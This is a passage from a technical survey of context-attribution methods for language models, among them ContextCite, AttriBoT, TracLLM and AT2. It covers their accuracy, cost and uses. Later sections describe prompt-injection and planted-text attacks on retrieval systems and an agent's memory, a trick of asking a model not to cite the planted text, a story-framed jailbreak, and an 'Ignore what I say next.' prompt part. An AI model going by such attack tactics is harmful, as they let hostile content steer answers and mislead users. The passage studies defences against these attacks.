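| PromptExp, similarity or overlap | Text | $n + 1$ |
| PromptExp, log-probability | Probability | $n + 1$ |
| PromptExp, Integrated Gradients | Internal | Repeated gradient passes for five output tokens |
| MExGen with C-LIME | Text | About $10n$ at each level |
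| CELL | Text | Up to a budget the user sets |
| Energy-based surrogate | Text | None, after 20,000 for training |
| Probabilistic attribution | Probabilities for the full vocabulary | One per vocabulary token for each prompt token |

Services also differ in how much access they give to token probabilities. A service that reports only the 20 most likely tokens may omit the probabilities that matter most, because removing an important sentence from the prompt can make the original answer very unlikely. MExGen's log-probability scalarizer may need the probability of any token in the vocabulary. Probabilistic attribution also needs probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which in practice means running the model locally.

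Lack of access to probabilities may harm attribution less than these requirements suggest. In the biography test, LIME scored 0.149 under entailment with Llama's probabilities and 0.131 with only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that C-LIME using only BERTScore could beat PartitionSHAP using log-probabilities, even on a log-probability test. The additional model calls are often the bigger drawback, particularly for long documents.

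## Finding which source in a long context was used, since 2024

Retrieval systems and long documents made the number of model runs a central problem. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, explained answers to questions about research papers, with prompts that averaged 4,116 tokens. Ablating each token on its own would take more than 4,000 runs per answer, while ablating each paragraph takes about 38. Doubling the number of units in a prompt roughly quadruples the computation for leave-one-out, because it needs twice as many runs on twice as much text.

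Larger units are also more useful to someone checking an answer against ten retrieved documents, because they can read a whole sentence or passage. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, but it can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

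### ContextCite's sparse linear fit

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, explains a response with a surrogate model fitted to random ablations. It is close to LIME, but it gives every ablation the same weight instead of favouring those that resemble the original prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the context into $n$ units, usually sentences, and leave the question alone.
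2. Draw $m$ random ablations, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Give the model each shortened prompt followed by the original response, and compute the probability $p$ of that response.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit of $p$ from which sentences remain. Its weights are the scores.

The logit is a way of stretching the probability scale:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

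Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so a linear model that adds up the effects of several sentences could predict an impossible value such as 1.3. Predicting the logit avoids this because a logit can be any real number. For long responses, the probability $p$ is tiny, so $1 - p$ is almost 1 and the logit is nearly equal to the log-probability.

Step 4 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. If $v_{ji}$ is 1 when ablation $j$ keeps sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $f(v_j)$ is the probability of the response under that ablation, LASSO chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

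$$\frac{1}{2m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( \text{logit} f(v_j) - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. In the meeting example, the four versions of the prompt give "Tuesday" log-probabilities of -0.2, -0.3, -3.2 and -3.5, which correspond to logits of about 1.5, 1.1, -3.2 and -3.5. Without the penalty, the fitted weights would be 4.59 for the sentence about Tuesday and 0.38 for the sentence about lunch. The penalty lowers them to 4.55 and 0.34, and would set any weight below 0.04 to zero.

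ContextCite needs few ablations because LASSO sets many of the weights to zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite explained the answer with 32 ablations. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights fit them perfectly. LASSO can succeed if most of the true weights are close to zero. In this example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

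In statistical theory, 32 random ablations can be enough because the number required is of the order of $k \log n$ if only $k$ of the $n$ sentences matter and their effects add up. Lengthening the context from 98 sentences to 980 would require only about 50% more ablations if the number of relevant sentences stayed the same. To check that this number is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, and counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. They found few relevant sentences, even in long contexts.

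A response can depend on several sentences at once. Asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-8B correctly named Steven Wilson and his album "Grace for Drowning". ContextCite gave similar scores, from 1.46 to 1.82, to four sentences. Two were about the album and its release date, and two were about Wilson's career, including his work with King Crimson.

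### ContextCite's accuracy and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. In TyDi QA, a model answers a question from an entire Wikipedia article. In HotpotQA, it combines facts from several short documents while ignoring others, and in CNN DailyMail, it summarises a news article. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. In further tests, they added two models, Mistral-7B and the larger Llama-3-70B, and MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions.

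The researchers compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights averaged over all heads and layers, the size of the gradient, and the similarity in meaning between each context sentence and the response. They explained each sentence of a response separately and measured the top-$k$ log-probability drop for one, three and five context sentences, along with the linear datamodeling score. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods across the datasets and models. Using more ablations, up to 256, could improve it further.

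Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so testing it on only one of these models could have misled a user about the other. Attention rollout and gradient times input also did worse than ContextCite in the additional tests.

Weighting the ablations equally also worked better than weighting them as Kernel SHAP does, which identified sentences with less influence, especially when there were few ablations. With 98 sentences, almost every random ablation keeps between 39 and 59 of them, while Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to each ablation that keeps nearly all or nearly none.

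ContextCite saves more computation over leave-one-out when the context is longer. TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences and the longest had 872, so 32 runs are far fewer than leave-one-out requires. MS MARCO contexts averaged only 36 sentences, so the saving there is small. At any context length, an analyst can use the same 32 runs to explain every statement in a response, by recording each statement's probability under each ablation and fitting a separate linear model for each statement. The runs are independent, so they can be processed in parallel.

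ContextCite can also attribute statements to individual words. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic, it matched or beat the other methods with words, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many words, so fewer weights are zero, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do. Attributing statements to words accurately may therefore take more ablations.

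### When linearity fails

A linear model assumes that each sentence has the same effect regardless of which others are present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails when many sentences contain the same information, because the response changes only if all of them are missing.

The meeting example shows how quickly scores shrink. Suppose several sentences state the day, and any one of them is enough to raise the model's probability of answering "Tuesday" from 4% to 82%, a difference of 4.67 in logits. A particular copy affects this probability only when the random ablation has removed all the others.

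| Sentences stating the day | Expected score of each, ignoring the penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.009 |

When the context contains two copies of a source, ContextCite does better than leave-one-out, which would give each copy a score of zero. With ten copies, there is only about a 3% chance that any of 32 random ablations removes them all. If none does, the probability of the response never falls, and every copy gets a score of zero.

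A user can test the linear fit by setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the scores predict their effects. In the ten-copy example, however, these ablations would probably also keep at least one copy, so the test would be unlikely to expose the problem. Linear models fitted to 256 ablations were broadly accurate on randomly chosen examples from three datasets.

ContextCite can also miss an indirect source, because it keeps the earlier part of the response in place when it scores a later sentence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the model can calculate the age from its own first sentence, so the passage that gave the year may receive a score near zero for the second sentence.

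### Making leave-one-out faster

Liu and colleagues looked for faster ways to approximate leave-one-out. Their system, AttriBoT, combines several techniques, and users can choose which ones to apply.

The first technique avoids repeated work. A transformer computes a key and a value for each token using only that token and earlier ones. Deleting the fiftieth sentence therefore leaves the keys and values of the first 49 unchanged, so the software can store and reuse them. Averaged over all positions, this saves about half the computation. In practice it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster and left the scores almost unchanged. ContextCite cannot benefit as much, because a random ablation usually removes one of the first few sentences, which changes the keys and values of everything after it.

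AttriBoT can also score paragraphs before sentences, much as MExGen does. It deletes each paragraph in turn, keeps those with the highest scores, joins them into a shorter context and deletes their sentences one at a time. For a document of 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, ordinary leave-one-out processes 99 sentences in each of 100 runs, or 9,900 in total. If AttriBoT keeps the top two paragraphs, it processes 900 sentences in the first stage and 380 in the second, which makes it 7.7 times faster.

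AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response with each context sentence removed in turn. It treats these scores as estimates of the large model's. Alternatively, the small model can shortlist sentences for the large model to score.

Liu and colleagues measured how well these approximations matched exact leave-one-out for Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA. The table shows Pearson correlations, and its speed-ups are theoretical limits for long contexts.

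| Technique | Speed-up | Agreement with the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing keys and values | 2 | Nearly exact |
| Scoring paragraphs first | Number of sentences per paragraph | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| 8B model instead of 70B | About 9 | Correlation of 0.94 |
| 1B model instead of 70B | About 70 | Correlation of 0.88 |
| 8B model shortlists ten sentences | About 9 | Shortlist contains 85% of the most influential sentences |

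Each technique reduces a different part of the work, so their speedups multiply. Some combinations made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. At that speed, explaining a response took about a thirtieth of the computation needed to generate it.

The main tests used HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and the research papers. Liu and colleagues counted a sentence or paragraph as influential if its exact leave-one-out score was a statistical outlier, then measured how highly each method ranked those outliers. AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation, and was usually the most accurate method for a given amount of computation. One exception was on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, where averaged attention did unexpectedly well for the computation it used.

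This comparison treats leave-one-out scores as the correct answer, which favours AttriBoT. ContextCite estimates a sentence's effect when about half of the context is missing, so it can disagree with leave-one-out without being wrong. AttriBoT also shares leave-one-out's weakness with repeated information, and it may discard two paragraphs that state the same fact before examining any of their sentences.

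The results with small models bear on whether an open model can help explain a commercial one. Scores from models in the same family agreed closely. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B to approximate the 70B Llama model, the method still worked but was somewhat less accurate. These tests used questions whose answers were in the supplied text, so agreement could be lower when the models have learned different facts.

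### Searching for several sources at once

Repeated sources matter especially when someone is looking for the cause of a bad answer, because an attacker may plant the same false claim in several places. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the $K$ passages that contributed most to a response.

TracLLM divides the context into halves, then quarters, and so on until there are more than $K$ groups. It scores each group as a single unit, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in two. It repeats this until every remaining group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, it begins with eight groups of 25 and scores at most 58 groups over six rounds.

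Any attribution method can score the groups, but the main choice is Shapley values estimated from random orders. With ten orders, scoring 58 groups takes about 580 runs, compared with about 2,000 for scoring all 200 passages separately. Shapley values suit this search because they can detect passages that matter only together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model's conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie depends on both a passage stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another stating that Bob is taller than Charlie.

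In that example, a passage contributes a lot only if the other is already in the prompt. Averaging over all orders dilutes this contribution, so TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, such as the top 20%. It also runs the search with several attribution methods and gives each passage its highest score from any of them. Both changes make influential passages easier to find, but unlike Shapley values, the resulting scores don't divide a fixed total among the passages.

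Wang and colleagues proved that TracLLM's search returns a whole set of passages in two idealised cases, if $K$ is at least the size of the set and the Shapley values are exact. In the first case, the model gives the response exactly when every passage in the set is present. In the second, it gives the response exactly when at least one of them is. A real model's behaviour can fall between these cases, and Shapley values estimated from a limited number of orders contain errors.

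Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by planting text that made Llama 3.1 8B give a wrong answer, then checking whether each method could find it. In documents from MuSiQue, which average about 11,000 words, they inserted the same instruction five times. For Natural Questions, they added five false texts per question to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages. Precision is the share of the passages a method returned that contained planted text.

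| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| One passage at a time | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
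| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one planted text left the others in place. TracLLM was the most accurate method, but a simpler one tied with it on MuSiQue and came close on Natural Questions, in about 1% of the time. The simpler method gives the model each passage alone with the question and measures the probability of the original response. This works when any one planted text is enough to produce the wrong answer, as was generally true here. It should fail on the example about heights, where the model needs two passages. The table shows that TracLLM can find planted texts that repeat the same claim, but it is weak evidence that the slower search is worthwhile when the answer depends on several passages together.

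TracLLM normally needs the probability of the response. For models that return only text, it can use BLEU, a measure of overlapping words, to compare the new answer with the original.

### Learning from the model's internal states

The methods above rerun the model for each new response. Two methods from 2025 avoid most of these reruns by using numbers the model has already computed.

TokenShapley, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), is for users who want to trace a single name, date or number in a response. It stores the model's internal vector at each position in the context, together with the token that came next. To explain a response token, it searches the store for vectors similar to the one from which the model predicted that token. In effect, it treats the context as the data for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a label from the most similar stored examples.

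This substitution makes Shapley values easy to compute. Once the examples are sorted by similarity, a formula gives the exact values for a nearest-neighbour classifier without testing every subset. Suppose a classifier uses only the nearest example, and the three stored tokens, from nearest to furthest, are "Tuesday", "Friday" and "Tuesday". Their Shapley values for the prediction "Tuesday" are 5/6, -1/6 and 1/3. "Friday" has a negative value because the prediction would be wrong if only "Friday" and the furthest token were available.

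Xiao and colleagues reported accuracy 11% to 23% higher than earlier methods on four benchmarks. However, the Shapley values are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier but not for the language model. A token can have a high value because the model was in a similar state when reading it, even if removing the token would not change the response.

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses attention weights but learns from ablations which of them to trust. Some heads copy facts from the context and others attend to seemingly unrelated words, so AT2 gives each head its own coefficient. If $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $s_i$, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the response, the score is

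$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients $\theta$ for it. The training data are 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each. AT2 adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the sources left after an ablation and the logit of the response's probability. It thus learns to predict what ContextCite measures, but the coefficients also apply to new prompts.

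Training AT2 takes the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes. Explaining a response then took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute attention weights it had not saved. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per response, so AT2 saves computation once a user has explained about 2,000 responses from the same model.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients and ContextCite's procedure using 32 to 256 ablations. The context tests covered news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure did with many ablations. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly.

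AT2's coefficients worked about as well when trained on a general set of instructions as when trained on the task being tested, and coefficients learned with single tokens as units also worked for sentences. A user could therefore train AT2 once for each model. The useful heads differ between models, and the largest coefficients were in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B.

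These results partly answer Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention. Raw attention weights can be misleading, but a learned combination of them can predict the effects of ablations well. AT2 still cannot represent interactions between sources, because it adds up their separate contributions. Its scores also reflect the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens rather than the specific token generated. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%, it will probably attend to evidence for both, so evidence for "dog" can score highly even when the model generates "cat".

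### How many evaluations are necessary

AttriBoT's approximations work well in tests but come with no guarantee. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw and colleagues, November 2026) proves how many evaluations are enough to estimate every leave-one-out effect, under a stability assumption about the model.

Their method treats deletion as gradual. Each unit $i$ has a value $w_i$ between 0, which keeps it in full, and 1, which removes it. In every attention head, the method multiplies the unit's share of attention by $1 - w_i$ before rescaling the shares to add up to 1:

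$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} (1 - w_j)\, e^{a_{tj}}\, u_j}{\sum_{j \le t} (1 - w_j)\, e^{a_{tj}}}$$

Here $a_{tj}$ is the result of comparing the query at position $t$ with the key at position $j$, $u_j$ is the value vector, and $o_t$ is the head's output. The formula treats each token as a unit. For longer units, all tokens in a unit share the same $w$.

The target's score is then a smooth function $\phi(w)$, which a Taylor series can describe near the full prompt:

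$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i T^{(1)}_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T^{(2)}_{ij} w_i w_j + \cdots$$

The first-order coefficients are the gradient, and higher-order coefficients describe curvature and interactions between units. Stability means that the coefficients shrink quickly as the order $r$ rises. For every positive number $B$ and every order $r \ge 1$, they must satisfy

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

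where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and $\alpha(B)$ does not grow with the length of the prompt. With $B = 4$, for instance, the limit falls by a factor of four at each order. Stability excludes functions that stay almost flat and then drop steeply, since these need large high-order coefficients. It also limits how many units can have large nonlinear effects, because the squared coefficients of the whole prompt must fit within a fixed total.

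Liaw and colleagues' algorithm uses that limit. One backward pass gives the first-order effect of every unit exactly. To estimate the higher-order effects, the algorithm picks a random direction in which to change all the values $w_i$ together and calculates how the gradient changes along it. This calculation, called a sketch, gives a noisy estimate for every unit at once. The algorithm combines many sketches, discarding the most extreme estimates. It then deletes the units whose estimates are likely to be least reliable, one at a time, to measure their effects directly.

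For a fixed probability of success, such as 99%, the number of evaluations needed to estimate all the effects to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ is of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

or $n$, if that is smaller. Apart from that cap, the length of the prompt does not appear. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations. Adapting an earlier algorithm for training data would have required a number of the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring smaller factors.

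Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for algorithms that can request only the function's value, its gradient and the gradient's derivatives along chosen directions. For some stable functions, no such algorithm can achieve the same accuracy with asymptotically fewer evaluations. The proof uses functions of the form $w^\top A w$, for which the leave-one-out effects are the diagonal entries of the matrix $A$. Each request reveals the product of $A$ with at most a couple of vectors, and too few products leave many diagonal entries uncertain. The bound does not rule out a faster algorithm that uses the known structure of a particular language model.

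The theorem describes how the work grows, but the actual amount can be large. With the constants in the proof, $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 99% chance of success, the algorithm would save nothing on prompts with fewer than about 19,500 units, because it would simply delete each unit. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it requires derivatives of the gradient. Fewer sketches may work in practice, but the proof would no longer guarantee the result.

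The experiment was too small to settle the question. It used one prompt, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about a heat-sensitive coating from 12 short passages. Only the seventh contained the answer. The researchers directly measured the effect of deleting that passage and used sketches only for the other 11, with eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The estimates varied less than those from the older type of sketch. With the seventh passage kept in the prompt, the size of the Taylor coefficients fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability.

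Liaw and colleagues describe these experiments as extremely minimal and note that deleting all 12 passages directly may be faster. The experiments also use only one prompt, so they do not test whether $\alpha(B)$ stays fixed as prompts grow. The number of evaluations is independent of prompt length under that assumption.

### Access and running cost

| Method | Minimum access | Work to explain one response |
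|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability | 32 or more runs |
| AttriBoT | Probability; control of the software to reuse keys and values | At most one run per unit, or far less with a small model |
| TracLLM | Probability, or text with BLEU | Often hundreds of runs |
| TokenShapley | Internal | A nearest-neighbour search over stored vectors |
| AT2 | Internal | Less than half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training |
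| Sketches | Internal | Derivatives for each sketch, plus some direct deletions |

If a service reports probabilities only for newly generated text, its users cannot rescore a fixed response. They would have to use TracLLM's text-only version or approximate the scores with an open model.

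## What the scores are used for

A program can use attribution scores to choose which sentences to give a model, which passages to delete or which text to train on, and researchers can measure whether its results improve. People can also use the scores to make decisions, but it is harder to test whether they decide better with them. In both cases, the extra model runs are justified only if a simpler method would not have produced the same improvement.

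### Checking and improving answers

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite can help a model check its own answers. They reasoned that an answer is more likely to be wrong if the sentences that led to it do not support it. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. For each answer, they used ContextCite with 256 ablations to find the highest-scoring sentences. They then showed the model only those sentences and asked whether it could conclude that the answer was correct. For HotpotQA, they included the whole of any short document that contained a high-scoring sentence. They used the model's probability of answering "yes" as a confidence score.

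The AUC of this confidence score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher when the model saw only the selected sentences than when it saw the whole context. The check could still reject a correct answer that the model gave from memory, because the selected sentences might have little relevance to that answer.

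The selected sentences can also improve the answers. In another experiment, the model answered from the whole context, ContextCite found the sentences it had used, and the model answered again from those alone. The average F1 score, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, rose on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The researchers kept 2 to 16 sentences for HotpotQA and 8 to 128 for Natural Questions.

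Pruning a context down to the sentences behind a wrong answer can lead to a better answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model can fail on a long context in two ways. It may find the right sentences but misread them because irrelevant text distracts it, in which case removing that text can help. It may also rely on the wrong sentences, and then pruning cannot help because those sentences remain.

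Both experiments compared ContextCite only with using the full context. Searching for sentences similar in meaning to the question would also shorten the context, without any ablations. The results are good evidence that a shorter context helps Llama-3-8B, but they do not show that 256 extra runs per answer are a sensible way to shorten it.

### Tracing a wrong answer to planted text

Web documents can contain text that an attacker planted to change a model's answer. The text may give the model an instruction (prompt injection) or state something false. If the attack works, the planted text caused the answer, so it should have a high attribution score.

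Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this with three sets of successful or partly successful attacks.

| Model and planted text | Cases | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, instructions written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, text optimised by a search algorithm | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, an instruction inside optimised text | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The reported overall figure is more than 95%, but both smaller sets fell below that. In some of the misses, the planted text had little effect. In one, it made the model mention the wrong variety of pool in an otherwise accurate description of a player, so most of the answer still came from the article.

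Another miss may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused when the researchers removed the planted text. The attribution counted as a miss because the test was based on the assumption that the planted text was the cause.

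TracLLM's search over groups of passages did little better than giving the model one passage at a time, which is much faster, when there were five planted texts that could each produce the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that TracLLM had a larger advantage in two other situations. The table shows the share of planted passages that each method found.

| Planted text | TracLLM | One passage at a time |
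|---|---|---|
| A single instruction | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| A single false text | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Two texts in a long document that work only together | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Two texts in a search database that work only together | 0.91 | 0.36 |

In the last two rows, one text contained the false answer and the other contained an instruction to use it. Neither text could produce the answer alone, so testing passages one at a time missed most of these texts. The model in those rows was GPT-4o-mini, and TracLLM had access only to the model's text output.

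An even simpler approach is to ask a model which passages support the answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests with planted false texts, 77% to 88% of the passages GPT-4o named were correct, about the same as for TracLLM (78% to 89%). With planted instructions, 63% to 83% were correct, compared with 94% to 98% for TracLLM. A model asked for supporting passages can easily miss an instruction, because an instruction doesn't support an answer in the way a false statement does. Attackers can also interfere with this approach by adding a request not to cite their text, which lowered GPT-4o's figures for false texts to between 37% and 55%.

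Deleting the passages that TracLLM found usually stopped the attack. With three planted instructions per document, the model gave the attacker's answer for 77% to 96% of questions before the deletion and 0% to 3% afterwards. With three planted false texts, the rate fell from 39–68% to 7–19%. Much of what remained was ordinary error, since the model gave the same wrong answers 5% to 17% of the time without an attack. An attack can survive one deletion if it plants more texts than TracLLM returns, so Wang and colleagues also repeated the search and deletion until the answer changed. With ten planted instructions, this took about two searches on average and lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

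TracLLM also worked on an agent, a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions. The agent handled healthcare tasks and consulted 50 records of past experience, three of which the researchers had planted. TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted records under five kinds of attack. Removing the five records TracLLM selected lowered the attacks' success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%. The agent read all the records at once. Attribution is harder when an agent calls tools over many steps, because an early tool result can influence a late action through what the agent wrote in between.

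These tests begin with an answer that someone already knows is wrong. TracLLM returns a fixed number of passages even when the documents are harmless, so it can help users investigate an attack but not detect one.

### Exposing jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, often by placing the request inside a story or role. Token Highlighter, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for the parts of a prompt that make compliance more likely. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the method does not need to wait for the model's answer. Its target is an invented reply, such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." If $A$ is that reply, $x$ the prompt and $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$, the token's score is the size of the gradient:

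$$s_i = \big\| \nabla_{e_i} \log p(A \mid x) \big\|_2$$

The software averages the token scores to score a phrase or sentence. In the toolkit's example, a prompt describes a warrior who trains recruits, then asks how to teach them to cause physical harm. The question correctly scores highest, at 0.190, but only modestly above the two sentences that set the scene, which score 0.152 and 0.136.

The length of a gradient is never negative, so a word that makes the model less willing to comply could also get a high score. A developer who wants to use the scores to flag harmful prompts would need to know what scores harmless prompts get, and how often the method finds the request in a disguised prompt. A single example isn't enough to determine either. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

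### Improving prompts

Prompt writers often want to know which parts of a prompt help across many uses, not just which parts led to one response. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) studied this in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, using the question "3+2=". They placed one of seven instructions, or none, before the question and included or left out each of ten worked sums, five correct and five incorrect. They ran all $8 \times 2^{10} = 8{,}192$ resulting prompts on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

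The score for each prompt was the probability that the next token was "5", divided by its probability when the prompt contained only the question. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicted this ratio from the parts present. Because they tested every combination, each coefficient is simply the average ratio with a part minus the average without it. (For an instruction, the comparison is with prompts that had no instruction.)

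| Part of the prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.045 | -3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.069 | -2.929 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.228 | 0.127 |
| "1+3=2" | -0.450 | -0.745 |
| "2+2=3" | -0.586 | -0.144 |

All five incorrect sums lowered both models' scores, and the correct ones nearly always raised them, though usually by less. The effects of the instructions were much less predictable. Telling GPT-OSS-20B to pretend to be a math expert lowered its average probability of "5" from about 70% to about 4%. That does not necessarily mean the model became worse at arithmetic, because the score counts only the first token. A model that began with a few words of explanation would score poorly even if it then gave the right answer.

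The linear models explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B, and their coefficients agreed closely with Shapley values. Adding interactions between the sums showed that a second incorrect sum usually did less harm than the first, which is another case of repeated information having less effect. Lauziere and colleagues suggest applying the method to the instruction files that coding agents use. Those files would have to be divided into only a few parts, because each additional optional part doubles the number of prompts in a full test.

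Huang and colleagues studied systems in which a language model repeatedly writes optimisation algorithms, given the best code so far each time. They used AttnLRP, which passes relevance backward through the network, to explain the code that six open models wrote. The two parts of the prompt with the highest relevance per token were the example code, which ranked first for three models, and the short instruction to refine that code or create something new, which ranked first for the other three. The part that reported how well the example code had performed ranked last for all six.

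The researchers concluded that better example code should lead to better algorithms. Their system, BAG, therefore starts from a strong published algorithm and returns to one every ten rounds. They compared it with six other systems on 23 problems with yes-or-no variables and 24 with continuous variables, using three language models. BAG had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of problem set and model, and came second in the other.

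BAG's success is weak evidence that attribution is useful. BAG started with good algorithms, while the competing methods started with a task description and a random-search example, so it had more information. A developer could have thought of supplying good code without computing any scores. AttnLRP's relevance scores may also partly reflect copying, since example code helps a model predict variable names and syntax whether or not the algorithm is good. Huang and colleagues also used absolute values, which hide the direction of the influence.

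### Explaining code

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced FeatureSHAP for programmers who want to know which requirements shaped a model's code. It adapts TokenSHAP to larger units. A language model splits a written request into pieces such as a summary, a constraint or a description of the output, and a parser splits existing code into statements. FeatureSHAP's scalarizer is CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, structure and data flow of two programs, or BERTScore if the output is a written summary.

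Larger units save a lot of computation. Explaining a piece of generated code with them took about seven altered prompts, compared with about 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, the average time fell from about 51 seconds to 15, and the average price from about 1.5 cents to 0.2 cents.

To test accuracy, the researchers inserted into each prompt an irrelevant piece from another prompt in the same dataset. They kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, then measured the share of the total credit that went to the inserted piece, with a lower share being better.

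| Task and model | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini's ratings | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarising code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarising code, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

The test's design favours FeatureSHAP. In every case the researchers kept, removing the inserted piece restores the original prompt and leaves the output unchanged. According to their setup, FeatureSHAP used no random subsets, so it ranks pieces as leave-one-out does and must place the inserted piece last or tied for last. TokenSHAP has no such guarantee, because it removes one token at a time and leaves a damaged sentence.

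The simpler alternative was to have GPT-5-mini read the prompt and the output and assign the scores itself in a single call. It gave the inserted piece a lower average score than FeatureSHAP did in three of the eight combinations of task and model, although FeatureSHAP more often gave the piece exactly zero. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini can identify a piece that does not belong without any information about what influenced the other model. A harder test would include pieces that look relevant but have no effect, or look irrelevant but change the code.

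### Choosing what to train on

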